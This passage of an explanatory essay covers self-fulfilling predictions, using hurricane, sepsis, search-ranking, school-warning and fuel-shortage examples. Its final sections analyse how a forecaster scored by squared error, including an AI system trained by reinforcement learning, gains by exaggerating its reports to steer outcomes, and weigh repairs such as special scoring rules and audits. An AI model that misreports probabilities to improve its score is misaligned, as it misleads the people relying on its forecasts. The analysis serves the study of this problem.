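Most of the actions that save these lives are ordinary. In Columbia SIPA's *SIPA Report Finds that Better Weather Forecasts Will Save More Lives* (2026), Shrader mentions people who put off gardening or sport, and health workers who check on vulnerable residents.

Hurricane forecasts give people a few days to prepare, so they can protect property as well. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied the 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. Counties forecast to get hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protection than counties with a milder forecast. For the same actual wind and rain, damage in a county was $220 million higher when the forecast wind speed was 10 metres per second too low than when the forecast was perfect. Molina and Rudik estimate that forecasting improvements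 since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane.

All of these forecasts are useful and fairly short-range, but their response strength is zero, so not every useful prediction influences its outcome. Such exceptions are common, since people use weather forecasts every day.

### Forecasting the storm or forecasting the deaths

The only reason weather forecasts don't influence their outcomes is that they are scored against the weather. In the *h*(*T*, *A*) model, a temperature forecast doesn't affect the temperature, but a forecast of the number of deaths would affect that number, because it depends on what people do. Such forecasts may soon be in use. Harvey (2025), in *Scientists unveil better way to predict heat deaths*, reports on a method for predicting how many people might die when temperatures spike. The scientists hope it will help local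 authorities issue better alerts. If the alerts work, fewer people will die and the forecasts will look too high.

Suppose 120 people in a city would die in a heat wave if nobody published a forecast, and each death in a published forecast prompts enough extra care to prevent 0.2 deaths. A forecast of 100 deaths would be right, since 120 − 0.2 × 100 = 100. A forecast of 120 would lead to 96 deaths, so it would be less accurate but save 24 lives instead of 20. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* reaches a related conclusion about models that guide medical treatment, which is that developers should focus less on predictive performance and more on how a model changes treatment and patients' outcomes.

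People who design a forecast often have some choice about which outcome to score. Kleinberg and colleagues' main example was hip and knee replacements for patients on Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for somebody who dies soon afterwards. About 1.4% of patients died in the first month, and another 4.2% died over the rest of the year. The researchers left out the first month's deaths because the operation itself could have caused them, and the prediction was supposed to inform the decision to operate.

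Among the tenth of patients the model rated riskiest, 24% died during the remaining eleven months. Giving their operations to eligible patients with typical risk would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year. This estimate assumes that the surgery did not affect the later deaths, which the model's accuracy cannot confirm.

The city could do something similar with fuel by requesting and scoring a forecast of whether a delayed fuel ship will dock by midnight. The courier, the supplier and the driver could all use the answer, and none of them can affect the ship. Exaggerating would therefore not improve the system's score on that question. But drivers who hear that the ship will be late may still rush to the pumps and empty them. Scoring a different variable removes the forecast's influence on its own score but doesn't change its effect on the city. The forecast is also less useful to the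 courier firm, which has to work out for itself what a late ship means for this evening's fuel.

Even when nobody can change the event, a forecast may affect the record of it, as with the police patrols. A tornado warning that sends more people out to look could lead to reports of some weak tornadoes that would otherwise have been missed.

### Facts that are already settled

Some useful predictions can't influence their outcomes because the outcomes have already happened, though nobody knows them yet. Suppose a laboratory will report tomorrow whether a patient had an infection when the nurse drew a blood sample, and today a model estimates a 90% chance of infection. The doctor can isolate the patient and start treatment tonight, but neither will change what is in the sample, however fast the doctor reacts or however long the laboratory takes.

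Cases like this are an exception to step 2 of the argument, which requires people to act before the event. The infection has already happened, and the doctor only has to act before its consequences, such as the patient infecting someone else. A forecast issued at noon could likewise estimate how much fuel a depot held at eleven, and be scored when the morning's gauge readings come in. The supplier could use the estimate to decide whether to send a tanker, but a tanker that arrives at two cannot change what the depot held at eleven.

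A small change in the question can let a prediction influence its outcome. Predicting that a patient had an infection on Monday can't change whether they had it, but predicting that they will test positive on Friday can change the result if nobody has taken the sample yet, because the prediction may prompt doctors to start treatment on Wednesday that clears the infection. A prediction can also affect which facts people check. If doctors test only the patients whom the model rates as likely to have the infection, nobody will find out about the infections it missed, and its record will look better than it should.

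### When preparations add up

The claim that useful predictions influence their outcomes still holds when someone uses the prediction to change the outcome, as long as the action works and takes effect within the scoring window. The supplier has no reason to send a tanker unless it expects the tanker to change the outcome.

Predictions that people use to prepare can also influence their outcomes when many people's preparations add up. This happens only if the preparations use up, or add to, something the outcome depends on. A million people can carry umbrellas without affecting the rain, but ten thousand drivers who fill up because of a forecast fuel shortage can cause one, because their fuel comes from the same stations that the forecast is about.

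The same preparations can therefore affect the outcome of one forecast and not another. Shrader and colleagues report in *Fatal Errors* that electricity use responds to temperature forecasts. This response doesn't change the next day's temperature, but anyone forecasting the next day's electricity demand would have to allow for it. Molina and Rudik cite evidence that people stock up on emergency supplies before a hurricane. Stocking up doesn't affect the storm, but it could easily make a forecast of empty shelves come true.

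Preparations can also together make a bad outcome less likely. If courier firms and other businesses did without diesel for a thousand vans that evening, at 30 litres each, they would leave 30,000 litres for everyone else. A tanker might bring another 36,000. The stations would then have 366,000 litres to spare instead of 300,000, and emptying them would take 12,200 drivers instead of 10,000.

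## How quickly do outcomes respond to predictions in practice?

The reaction times in the fuel example are invented, but researchers have measured how outcomes respond to a few real predictions. The most familiar case is an investor's forecast that moves a share price. Others range from search results, which people act on within seconds, to school dropout warnings, whose outcomes take years to become known.

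### Search results: seconds

A search engine tries to put the result a user most wants at the top, so its ranking works like a prediction of what the user will click. If people tend to click whatever is at the top, the ranking will look right even when another order would have suited them just as well.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how much the order of search results affects clicks. They recruited 85 people, in person or by email, to install a browser extension. For each search, the extension randomly chose an arrangement, such as swapping the first two results, and applied it before the page appeared. This took about 40 milliseconds, and people in an early test gave no sign of noticing the changes. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they collected 45,625 usable clicks, almost all of them on Google.

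Google's top result got 43% of the clicks when it was shown first, 24% when the extension moved it to second place, and about 16% in third. Whatever order the extension used, the result in first place got the most clicks, so almost any of these rankings would have seemed correct once people had used it. Google's order did contain some information, though, since its top choice got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved them there.

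Because the extension chose the arrangements at random, the changes in order almost certainly caused the changes in clicks. The participants were not a representative sample, although the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for results that dropped two places. The researchers don't report how long people took to click, so "seconds" is only a reasonable guess from how people use search engines. A ranking also doesn't include a probability, so the 19-point drop can't be converted into a response strength.

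Clicks are an unusually direct outcome. A click is both the user's reaction to the ranking and the outcome the ranking predicts, so the effect lag is zero.

### Traffic and peak electricity demand: minutes to hours

Navigation apps could plausibly change traffic within minutes or hours, but the usual examples are hypothetical. Kehrenberg and colleagues, for instance, imagine drivers leaving a concert and jamming a small country road because they all follow an app's advice to avoid a partly blocked main road. Such examples don't show how large the effect is or how fast it builds up.

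Measuring the effect would be harder than it was for search. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues could treat each search separately, because the results one person sees don't affect what another clicks. Drivers do affect one another, because they share the roads. Suppose an app sent a random half of its users down the country road. They would slow traffic there and leave the main road emptier for the others. Both halves might then take equally long to get home, and the experiment would seem to show that the recommendation made no difference, even though the recommendation had changed the traffic on both roads. To avoid this, researchers would have to randomise whole evenings or towns, which would give them far fewer cases to compare.

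Some firms have a direct financial reason to act on forecasts of electricity demand. Until 2023, much of what a large British business paid towards the transmission network depended on how much power it used in three half-hours, known as Triads. These were the half-hours of highest national demand between November and February, at least ten days apart. Nobody could be sure which half-hours would count until the winter was over, so energy suppliers sent warnings when they expected a Triad that evening, and firms switched off equipment or ran their own generators. Texas charges large users in a similar way, based on their use during the quarter-hour of highest demand in each month from June to September.

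Warnings like these can turn out wrong because customers act on them. Suppose demand would otherwise reach 50 gigawatts on one evening in January and 49.5 on another in February, and only the higher peak will count. A supplier warns its customers that the January evening will count, and they cut their use by one gigawatt. The January peak falls to 49 gigawatts, so the February evening counts instead.

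In this case, the prediction's horizon was also much shorter than the time it could take to score it. The warning went out only a few hours before the half-hour in question, but a colder evening could displace that half-hour at any time before the end of February, so a supplier might have to wait months to find out whether its warning was right.

The mechanism is clear, but the size of its effect is hard to establish. Suppliers send warnings on the evenings when they expect the highest demand, so simply comparing evenings with and without warnings could make warnings appear to increase demand. Researchers can instead compare a firm's use on a warning evening with its use on similar evenings without a warning, but they have to decide which evenings are similar. A firm that watches the weather may also cut its use without a warning, because the charge gives it a reason to.

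### Sepsis alerts: hours

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it quickly. Many hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff when somebody seems likely to develop it. Most research on these alerts measures their accuracy, and much less measures how staff respond. In a 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, only three of the 11 studies looked at real-world outcomes.

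One of the three was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. With alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving at the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. The difference narrowed from 8.3 percentage points at one hour to 5.5 at three, so some patients who were treated faster would have received antibiotics soon afterwards anyway. These times are measured from arrival, not from the alert, so they don't show exactly how long doctors took to react.

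Another of the three, *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022), examined an alert system called TREWS. It looked at patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they may have responded fastest to the clearest cases, or on wards where care was better in other ways. The study is good evidence that patients did better when somebody reacted quickly, but weaker evidence that the alerts caused the improvement, because the system had flagged every patient in the comparison.

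An alert can also be accurate without telling doctors anything new. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied a widely used model made by the health records company Epic, using data from 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan between 2018 and 2020. They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who gets sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

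| Predictions included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% |
| Only those before doctors also ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs included antibiotics, so its predictions could reflect what doctors already suspected. The decline is also partly due to there being less information about a patient early in the stay. The score of a simpler model that ignored doctors' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the last two rows.

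Here the doctors influenced the prediction, rather than the reverse. An alert that arrives after a doctor has started treatment is neither useful nor influential, even if its record looks good. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the Epic model did not speed up antibiotics for sepsis patients. Epic has since overhauled the model, so these results don't show how well the current version works.

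Sepsis alerts can also affect how hospitals record the outcome. One of the two definitions of sepsis in the Michigan study came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which treats a blood culture followed by several days of antibiotics as evidence of infection. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both could therefore make the patient more likely to meet that definition of sepsis.

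### School dropout warnings: years

At the start of each school year, the state of Wisconsin estimates how likely its middle-school students are to finish high school on time. For an eighth grader, aged about 13, the outcome is nearly five years away. The state labels each student as low, moderate or high risk and advises schools to help the high-risk students first, for instance with tutoring or counselling, so that they graduate on time despite the warning.

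In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) tested whether risk labels affect graduation rates. They could not assign labels at random, so they used a *regression discontinuity design*, which here compares students whose scores fall just on either side of the cutoff between the high-risk and moderate-risk labels. These students are nearly identical apart from their labels, so any sudden jump in graduation rates at the cutoff is probably due to the label.

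The estimated effect of a high-risk label was an increase of 4.8 percentage points in the chance of graduating on time. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6, so the true effect could be zero or slightly harmful. An increase of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

The estimate applies only to students near the cutoff, in districts that looked at the system's results at least once a year. Students with much worse scores might respond differently. If the warnings had no effect, we can't tell from the study whether schools ignored them, lacked the money to act on them or offered help that didn't work. The estimate also measures the effect of the label, not of the stated probability, which is almost the same on both sides of the cutoff. The response could be a jump at some threshold,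 as with the policy makers who imposed distancing at 50%, and a single response strength wouldn't describe it.

In an earlier trial that looked for faster effects, the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in 2014 to use a similar warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. The schools found the system difficult to adopt, so the trial may partly have measured how long a school takes to start reacting to the warnings.

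The Wisconsin data also show that a forecast's errors can be a misleading guide to its influence. The system consistently underestimates students' chances of graduating, as it would if its warnings worked. But white students given about a 35% chance of graduating did so about 80% of the time. The labels can't explain most of that 45-point error if their effect on these students is similar to their effect near the cutoff.

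### How a harmful model can look accurate

Improving accuracy in a medical model can be a sign of harm. Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A hospital has been giving palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare those who won't live long enough to benefit, it builds a model that predicts who will survive for six months. The model gives low scores to patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops treating them. But these are the patients radiotherapy would have helped, because fast-growing tumours respond to it better than slow-growing ones do.

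To see what happens to the model's record, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everybody gets radiotherapy, 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months, and the model correctly predicts both rates. The hospital then stops treating the second group, and only 20 of them survive. The first group still gets radiotherapy, and 60 survive as before.

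Twenty more people have died, yet the model's AUC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups are now easier to tell apart. Its average squared error has also improved, from 0.24 to 0.22. The model gives patients in the second group a 40% chance of survival, and only 20% of them now survive, but their deaths have become so much more predictable that the error still fell. The damage shows up only in the model's *calibration*, which is how closely its predicted probabilities match what happens.

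A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have heart attacks without treatment. A model identifies the high-risk patients, their doctors give them a drug, and only 15 of them have heart attacks. The AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56, so a hospital that withdrew models when their accuracy declined would withdraw this one.

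A change in AUC therefore doesn't show whether a model helped or harmed patients unless the hospital also knows how it treated them before. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simple set-up, the hospital needs to know whether it used to treat everybody or nobody, and whether it now treats patients with good or bad prospects. The set-up has only two groups of patients, and real hospitals rarely treat everybody or nobody. But the simulations produced harmful models with improved AUCs without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

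They also prove that in this set-up, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for deciding on treatment. If patients with a 40% forecast survived 40% of the time under the old policy and still do under the new one, the new policy hasn't changed their survival rate. This result applies only when people use a forecast to change the outcome it predicts. A rain forecast can stay calibrated and still help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

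### Finding out whether a prediction had any influence

Calibration is also an unreliable test of whether a model influences outcomes. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that a model causes from changes that would have happened anyway, such as an ageing population. Both can make a model's probabilities wrong, so a hospital that compares its patients before and after deployment may blame the model for a change it didn't cause. Comparing patients with high and low predictions doesn't work either, because if the patients rated as high-risk die more often, the model may simply have been right about them.

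The most direct solution is to assign predictions at random. In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) describe how to do this for yes-or-no predictions. Each person gets a prediction by coin toss, regardless of their true prospects. On average, the two groups differ only in their predictions, so if the outcome is significantly more common in one group, the predictions must have affected it. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest running the test during data collection, before anyone trains or deploys a model.

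They also work out how many people the test needs. If *a* and *b* are the shares of the two groups in which the outcome occurs, each group needs about

*N* = 3.84 × (*a* + *b*)(2 − *a* − *b*) / (2(*a* − *b*)²)

people, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. At this size, the expected difference only just counts as significant, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. To find it four times out of five, the groups have to be about twice as large.

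The table applies the formula to some of the cases above, as if researchers had assigned each prediction individually at random. For Wisconsin, it uses an assumed graduation rate of 83% for students given a moderate-risk label, which is the average for that category. The last two rows use the fuel model without deliveries, with the city tossing a coin each day to decide whether to announce a 60% or a 20% chance of a shortage.

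| Predictions compared | How often the outcome occurs | Needed per group to detect the effect half the time | Needed per group to detect it four times out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search result in first or second place | 43% or 24% | 50 searches | 100 searches |
| Sepsis alerts or standard care | 68% or 60% | 260 patients | 530 patients |
| High-risk or moderate-risk label | 88% or 83% | 420 students | 850 students |
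| Fuel forecast, eight-hour window | 33% or 18% | 60 days | 120 days |
| Fuel forecast, two-hour window | 16% or 12% | 630 days | 1,300 days |

The fuel forecaster would need about eight months of daily forecasts to detect the eight-hour effect reliably, and about seven years to detect the two-hour effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl call settings like the two-hour case *regions of indistinguishability*, where predictions affect outcomes but the available sample is too small to show it. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were too few to detect the effect when the two rates were nearly equal. Finding no influence is therefore weak evidence that there is none, especially for a city that can issue only one forecast a day.

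The simplest version of the test assumes that everybody responds the same way. If a warning made shortages more likely where drivers read it and less likely where depot managers did, the two effects could cancel out. The city would then find no difference on average, even though the forecast had changed the outcome almost everywhere.

Random predictions can also do harm. Few hospitals would tell doctors at random that a patient was safe from sepsis, and a city that randomly announced a 60% chance of a fuel shortage might cause one. During the European Commission's case against Google, an experiment on the search engine Bing had to stop after a week because it was making the results noticeably worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their own changes small for that reason. Cutoffs like Wisconsin's avoid some of these problems because they use labels that people would have received anyway,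 but researchers can measure the effects only near the cutoff.

### Do shorter horizons bring more influence?

The measured effects can't be compared across horizons, even though they shrink as the horizon gets longer. The order of search results changed clicks by 19 percentage points within seconds, sepsis alerts changed early antibiotic treatment by 8 points within an hour, and high-risk labels changed graduation by perhaps 5 points over several years. But one study moved a link, another introduced an alert system and the third compared two labels, and the sizes of those changes have no common unit.

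The outcomes also differ in how directly they follow from the reader's reaction. Clicking a link is itself the reaction, and so is giving antibiotics. For a label to affect graduation, a school has to notice it and offer help, and the help has to keep a teenager in education for years. If Wisconsin had measured whether a counsellor met each high-risk student within a month, the effect might have been much larger. Cost also matters, since someone has to pay for tutoring, while clicking the first link is free.

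Even among the sepsis alerts, horizon is a poor guide to whether a prediction speeds up treatment. The Thai system and the Epic model both warned about the next few hours, but only the Thai system led to faster treatment in the studies described above. The difference could have many causes, including the staff, the hospitals and the quality of the alerts.

Small short-term effects can also add up to large long-term ones. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a price-comparison website that gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and suppose that 70% of those visitors arrive while the site is one of the top two results. They calculate that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic by rearranging the page and adding advertisements and shopping boxes. Each visitor reacts within seconds, but losing 30% of its traffic for a year might put the site out of business. Whether the site survives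 the year could then depend heavily on the ranking, even though a year is millions of times longer than a visitor takes to react.

These cases also probably overrepresent large, fast effects, which are the easiest to measure. Each was studied because somebody had noticed or suspected an influence and found a way to measure it. Studying a five-year effect takes five years, and a forecast with little influence rarely gives anyone a reason to run an experiment. The cases therefore show that some predictions can change what people do within seconds or hours, but not how common this is.

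None of these studies varied the horizon while keeping the prediction, the readers and the outcome the same, and it is unclear whether anybody has. The Thai trial comes closest, because it measured the same response at two times. The alerts had a larger effect on whether patients had received antibiotics within one hour than within three, which fits the version of the fuel model in which effects fade. But this is one trial, the two figures are close, and it measured the doctors' reaction rather than the onset of sepsis that the alerts predicted.

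A direct test would randomise both the horizon and the prediction. For example, similar towns could receive forecasts of the evening's electricity demand either two or eight hours ahead, with the stated figure nudged slightly up or down at random. The difference in demand between towns given higher and lower figures would measure the forecast's influence at each horizon. Small nudges would do little harm but would also have small effects, so the test might need many towns or several winters.

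## Does a short-sighted predictor gain by steering its outcome?

A short-sighted predictor won't use one forecast to make later ones easier, but it can still gain by steering the outcome of the current one. If people react to the forecast, a predictor scored by squared error can improve its expected score by misreporting slightly, because making the outcome more certain can reduce the expected error by more than the misreporting adds.

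### The best report under squared error

The fuel equation from earlier, *q* = 0.10 + 0.5*p*, has its fixed point at 20%. Written around that point, it becomes *q* = 0.20 + 0.5(*p* − 0.20). For any fixed point *p*\* and response strength *α*, the same kind of response is

*q* = *p*\* + *α*(*p* − *p*\*).

Suppose a refinery strike puts the fixed point at 60%, and the response strength is 0.386, the value for an eight-hour window. If the system states 60%, it is exactly right, and its expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it states 61%, the true probability rises to about 60.4%. The error of 0.6 percentage points adds about 0.00004 to the penalty, but the shortage is now slightly more certain, which reduces the penalty by about 0.0008, roughly twenty times as much. The system therefore lowers its expected penalty by exaggerating.

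To find out how far the system should go, let *d* be the distance between the report and the fixed point. The expected penalty is

(1 − *α*)²*d*² + (*p*\* + *αd*)(1 − *p*\* − *αd*) = *p*\*(1 − *p*\*) − *α*(2*p*\* − 1)*d* + (1 − 2*α*)*d*².

The middle term on the right is the gain from pushing the outcome away from 50%. It grows in proportion to *d*, while the last term, the net cost of going further, grows with *d*². For a small enough *d* the gain is always bigger. If *α* is below 0.5, the penalty is lowest where its slope is zero, which makes the best report

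*p* = *p*\* + *α*(2*p*\* − 1) / (2(1 − 2*α*)),

as long as the answer lies between 0 and 1. If it comes out above 1, the best report is 1, and if it comes out below 0, the best report is 0. Once *α* reaches 0.5 the last term is no longer a cost, and with a fixed point of 60% the best report is simply 1.

The table uses response strengths from the fuel model without deliveries, where a longer scoring window allows a stronger response. The fixed point stays at 60%, so only the response strength varies.

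| Scoring window | *α* | Best report | True probability after that report | Expected penalty (0.24 if honest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.095 | 61.2% | 60.1% | 0.2399 |
| 4 hours | 0.234 | 64.4% | 61.0% | 0.2390 |
| 8 hours | 0.386 | 76.9% | 66.5% | 0.2335 |
| 24 hours | 0.496 | 100% | 79.8% | 0.2016 |

The best report already reaches 100% when *α* is about 0.44. The calculation involves only the current question, so making the system myopic does not remove its incentive to steer the outcome.

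On an ordinary day the same incentive works in the opposite direction. The chance of a shortage is 10% without a forecast, and the honest eight-hour forecast is about 16%. The predictor scores best by reporting 0%, which leaves the true chance at 10% and cuts the expected penalty from about 0.136 to 0.10. The city gets fewer shortages than it would with an honest forecast, but a hospital that believed the 0% would have no reason to fill its generator. Squared error rewards certainty about either outcome, shortage or no shortage, so the steering helps people only by luck.

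The forecast with the best score can happen to produce a very bad outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. As with the social distancing policy, no published forecast can be correct. If the system states 90%, the patient gets the extra care, and the expected penalty is 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65. If it states exactly 70%, the patient doesn't get the extra care, and the expected penalty is only 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. No other forecast has a lower expected penalty, so a system that optimized only its score on this one patient would state 70%.

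Rubi and Johannes give a reason to expect milder results in general. A forecast changes the world through people's reactions to it, and people who can see that an action will end badly for them won't take it. So the forecasts that do fulfill themselves should tend to describe outcomes their readers like. Rubi and Johannes acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover actions that are sensible for each person but bad for everyone, as when investors sell because they expect a falling market. The drivers in the noon forecast are in the same position. The doctors in Hudson's example follow a reasonable rule, but the number they were given is wrong.

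### How far from the truth?

The straight-line response simplifies the algebra, but the problem doesn't depend on it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the problem arises for every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives an honest report a higher expected score than every other report when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some response dampens the forecast's influence, has only that fixed point, and still makes another report score better than the fixed point.

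They also find that such cases are the norm. If the response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero, leaving aside reports of exactly 0 or 100%. As the 61% example shows, a small step away from a fixed point loses almost no accuracy, so the fixed point can be the best report only if that step also gains nothing, which would take a coincidence. Under squared error, this happens if the forecast has no influence at that point or if the fixed point is exactly 50%.

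However, with squared-error scoring and two outcomes, the best report differs from the true probability by at most *α* times the report's distance from 50%. In the straight-line case, the difference equals this limit unless the report is 0 or 100%. For the eight-hour forecast, the difference is 0.386 × 26.9, or about 10.4 percentage points, which matches the table. No report can be more than 50 points from 50%, so the error cannot exceed *α*/2, which is about 19 points for the eight-hour window and 5 for the two-hour one.

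In Oesterheld and colleagues' simulations, errors grow with influence until the response strength reaches about 0.5, then shrink. In the worst case, the fixed point is barely above 50%, the system reports 100%, and the true probability is 75%. At higher response strengths, the outcome follows the forecast more closely, so exaggerated forecasts become more accurate. At a response strength of 1, every forecast is correct.

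A reader who knew that the system was maximising its score and that *α* was 0.386 could undo the exaggeration by subtracting 0.386 × 27 from a forecast of 77%, which gives about 67%. But somebody would have to measure *α* first, which the previous section showed to be slow and sometimes harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the forecaster knows how people will respond but the person setting the scoring rule does not.

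To see how large the errors might be with more outcomes, they generated 1,000 random straight-line responses for forecasts over five outcomes and searched for the best report in each. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best report and the true probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to shifting about seven percentage points from one outcome to another. In a quarter of the runs, the distance was at least 0.138, or a shift of about ten points. The position of the fixed point affected the error more than the strength of the response did.

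The averages reported for the simulations imply a typical response strength of about 0.56 by the paper's measure, so most of the simulated forecasters had more influence than the fuel forecast ever has. The simulations show that serious misreporting doesn't need a contrived response, but they don't estimate how much of it would happen with real forecasts.

### A repair for two outcomes

With two outcomes, a different scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The proof uses a rule whose stakes grow exponentially with the stated probability *p*, as e^(*kp*). The best report then overstates the truth by *α*/*k*, provided that report is between 0 and 1, so a large enough *k* makes the overstatement negligible. The system still gains by pushing the probability up, but the penalty for being wrong rises so steeply that it soon stops pushing.

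The drawback is that accuracy matters far more for some forecasts than for others. Keeping the eight-hour fuel forecast accurate to within one percentage point requires a *k* of about 39. A small misreport is then penalized roughly 600 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a model trained this way might be much worse at probabilities near one half, and that nobody would pay a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy in one range and a few cents in another. They also prove that every rule that keeps errors this small has this defect, because the spread in penalties grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. A looser target is more practical. If the city can accept a five-point error, the ratio falls from 600 to less than 4.

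The repair doesn't make all fixed points equally rewarding for the system either. In the bank example, a rule whose stakes grow with the stated chance of a run would reward the 90% fixed point more, and a rule whose stakes shrink as that chance grows would reward the 10% one more. Whoever sets the rule can therefore choose which fixed point is rewarded more, but to choose well they must know in advance which one is better, and for many questions they won't.

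The repair fails when there are three or more outcomes, as when the fuel forecast distinguishes between no dry stations, some dry stations and most stations dry. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can then guarantee arbitrarily small errors, whatever its stakes. When influence is weak, the smallest error bound a rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to the influence.

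Boeken and colleagues prove a broader impossibility result for ordinary scoring rules and suggest a different remedy: scoring an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it brings about. For a yes-or-no event with forecast *p* and resulting probability *q*, this means penalizing the system for (*p* − *q*)² but not for the event's own uncertainty. No score based on a single outcome has (*p* − *q*)² as its expected value. The expected score is an average of the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by *q* and 1 − *q*, so for a given forecast it is linear in *q* and can't match (*p* − *q*)², which is quadratic.

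Two independent outcomes that follow the same forecast are enough to remove the incentive to steer. Suppose two similar cities receive the same forecast probability *p* of a fuel shortage, and let *y*₁ and *y*₂ be 1 for a shortage and 0 for none. If the penalty is (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂), its expected value is (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is the probability of a shortage given the forecast. This is zero at every fixed point, where *p* = *q*, and positive everywhere else, so the system gains nothing by making shortages more certain. But the two cities have to respond in the same way without affecting each other, and a forecast of a run on a particular bank has no comparable second outcome.

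### Would audits keep a forecaster honest?

Human experts can be audited as well as scored. For example, an investigator can demand documents from a financial institution that publishes a suspicious figure. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds such audits to the model. The further a report is from the original probability, the more likely an audit is to expose it, and an exposed expert is penalized. When the outcome's probability responds linearly to the report, the original probability is also the fixed point.

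Chan finds that audits reduce the exaggeration but never remove it, however large the penalty for failing one. A very small misreport is very unlikely to fail an audit, so it still carries almost no expected penalty. Suppose the expected penalty is the square of the distance between the report and the fixed point. With the fixed point at 60% and an *α* of 0.386, audits lower the best report from 77% to about 63%. If the penalty for failing is ten times as large, the best report falls to 60.4%, which might be good enough for practical purposes.

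Complete honesty requires dropping the score. If the expert receives a fixed salary instead, the audit penalty is the only part of the reward that depends on the report, and the expert minimises it by being honest. However, the auditor needs some idea of the right answer, and an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as an accurate one. Chan acknowledges this weakness and adds that it is unclear how anyone would impose an audit penalty on an algorithm.

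In a second version of Chan's model, confident forecasts push the outcome back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. Chan counts a report as honest if it equals the original probability. But here an honest forecast of 90% would lower the candidate's true chance to about 64%, so readers who relied on it would be badly wrong. Penalising every departure from the original probability would then keep the forecast inaccurate.

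### What training rewards

All these results describe the report that would score best. Whether a trained system would make that report depends partly on how its training uses the score.

Suppose engineers publish a forecast, wait for the outcome and adjust the model so that its forecast would have been closer to that outcome. They treat the outcome as given, even though the forecast helped to produce it. The adjustments stop at a fixed point, where the stated probability matches the true one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several methods of this kind lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. One is gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, which changes the network's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. When there are several fixed points, arbitrary factors such as the starting forecast determine which one the model reaches. A prediction market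 also ends up close to a fixed point if no single trader has much influence.

In *reinforcement learning*, by contrast, the system tries various outputs, and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. If the reward is the score on a live forecast, it reflects any effect the forecast had on the outcome. With enough trials, this training would move the eight-hour forecast from 60% towards 77%, even if the system had no concept of influence.

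Detecting this gain could take an enormous number of trials, though. Suppose one system always states 60% and another always states the best report from the table, and each publishes forecasts in its own set of cities. With an eight-hour window, the exaggerating system's penalty is lower by 0.0065 on average, but single penalties vary so much that detecting the difference half the time would take about 6,700 forecasts from each system. With a two-hour window it would take about 6.7 million, and with a 24-hour window about 440. Detecting that forecasts influence shortages at all would take far fewer, because the change in the outcome is much larger than the gain in score.

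A forecaster that makes one prediction a day for one city would never learn to exaggerate this way, but a system that makes predictions for millions of users might collect enough results to learn it in an afternoon. A system that can already reason about its readers may not need any trials to learn it.

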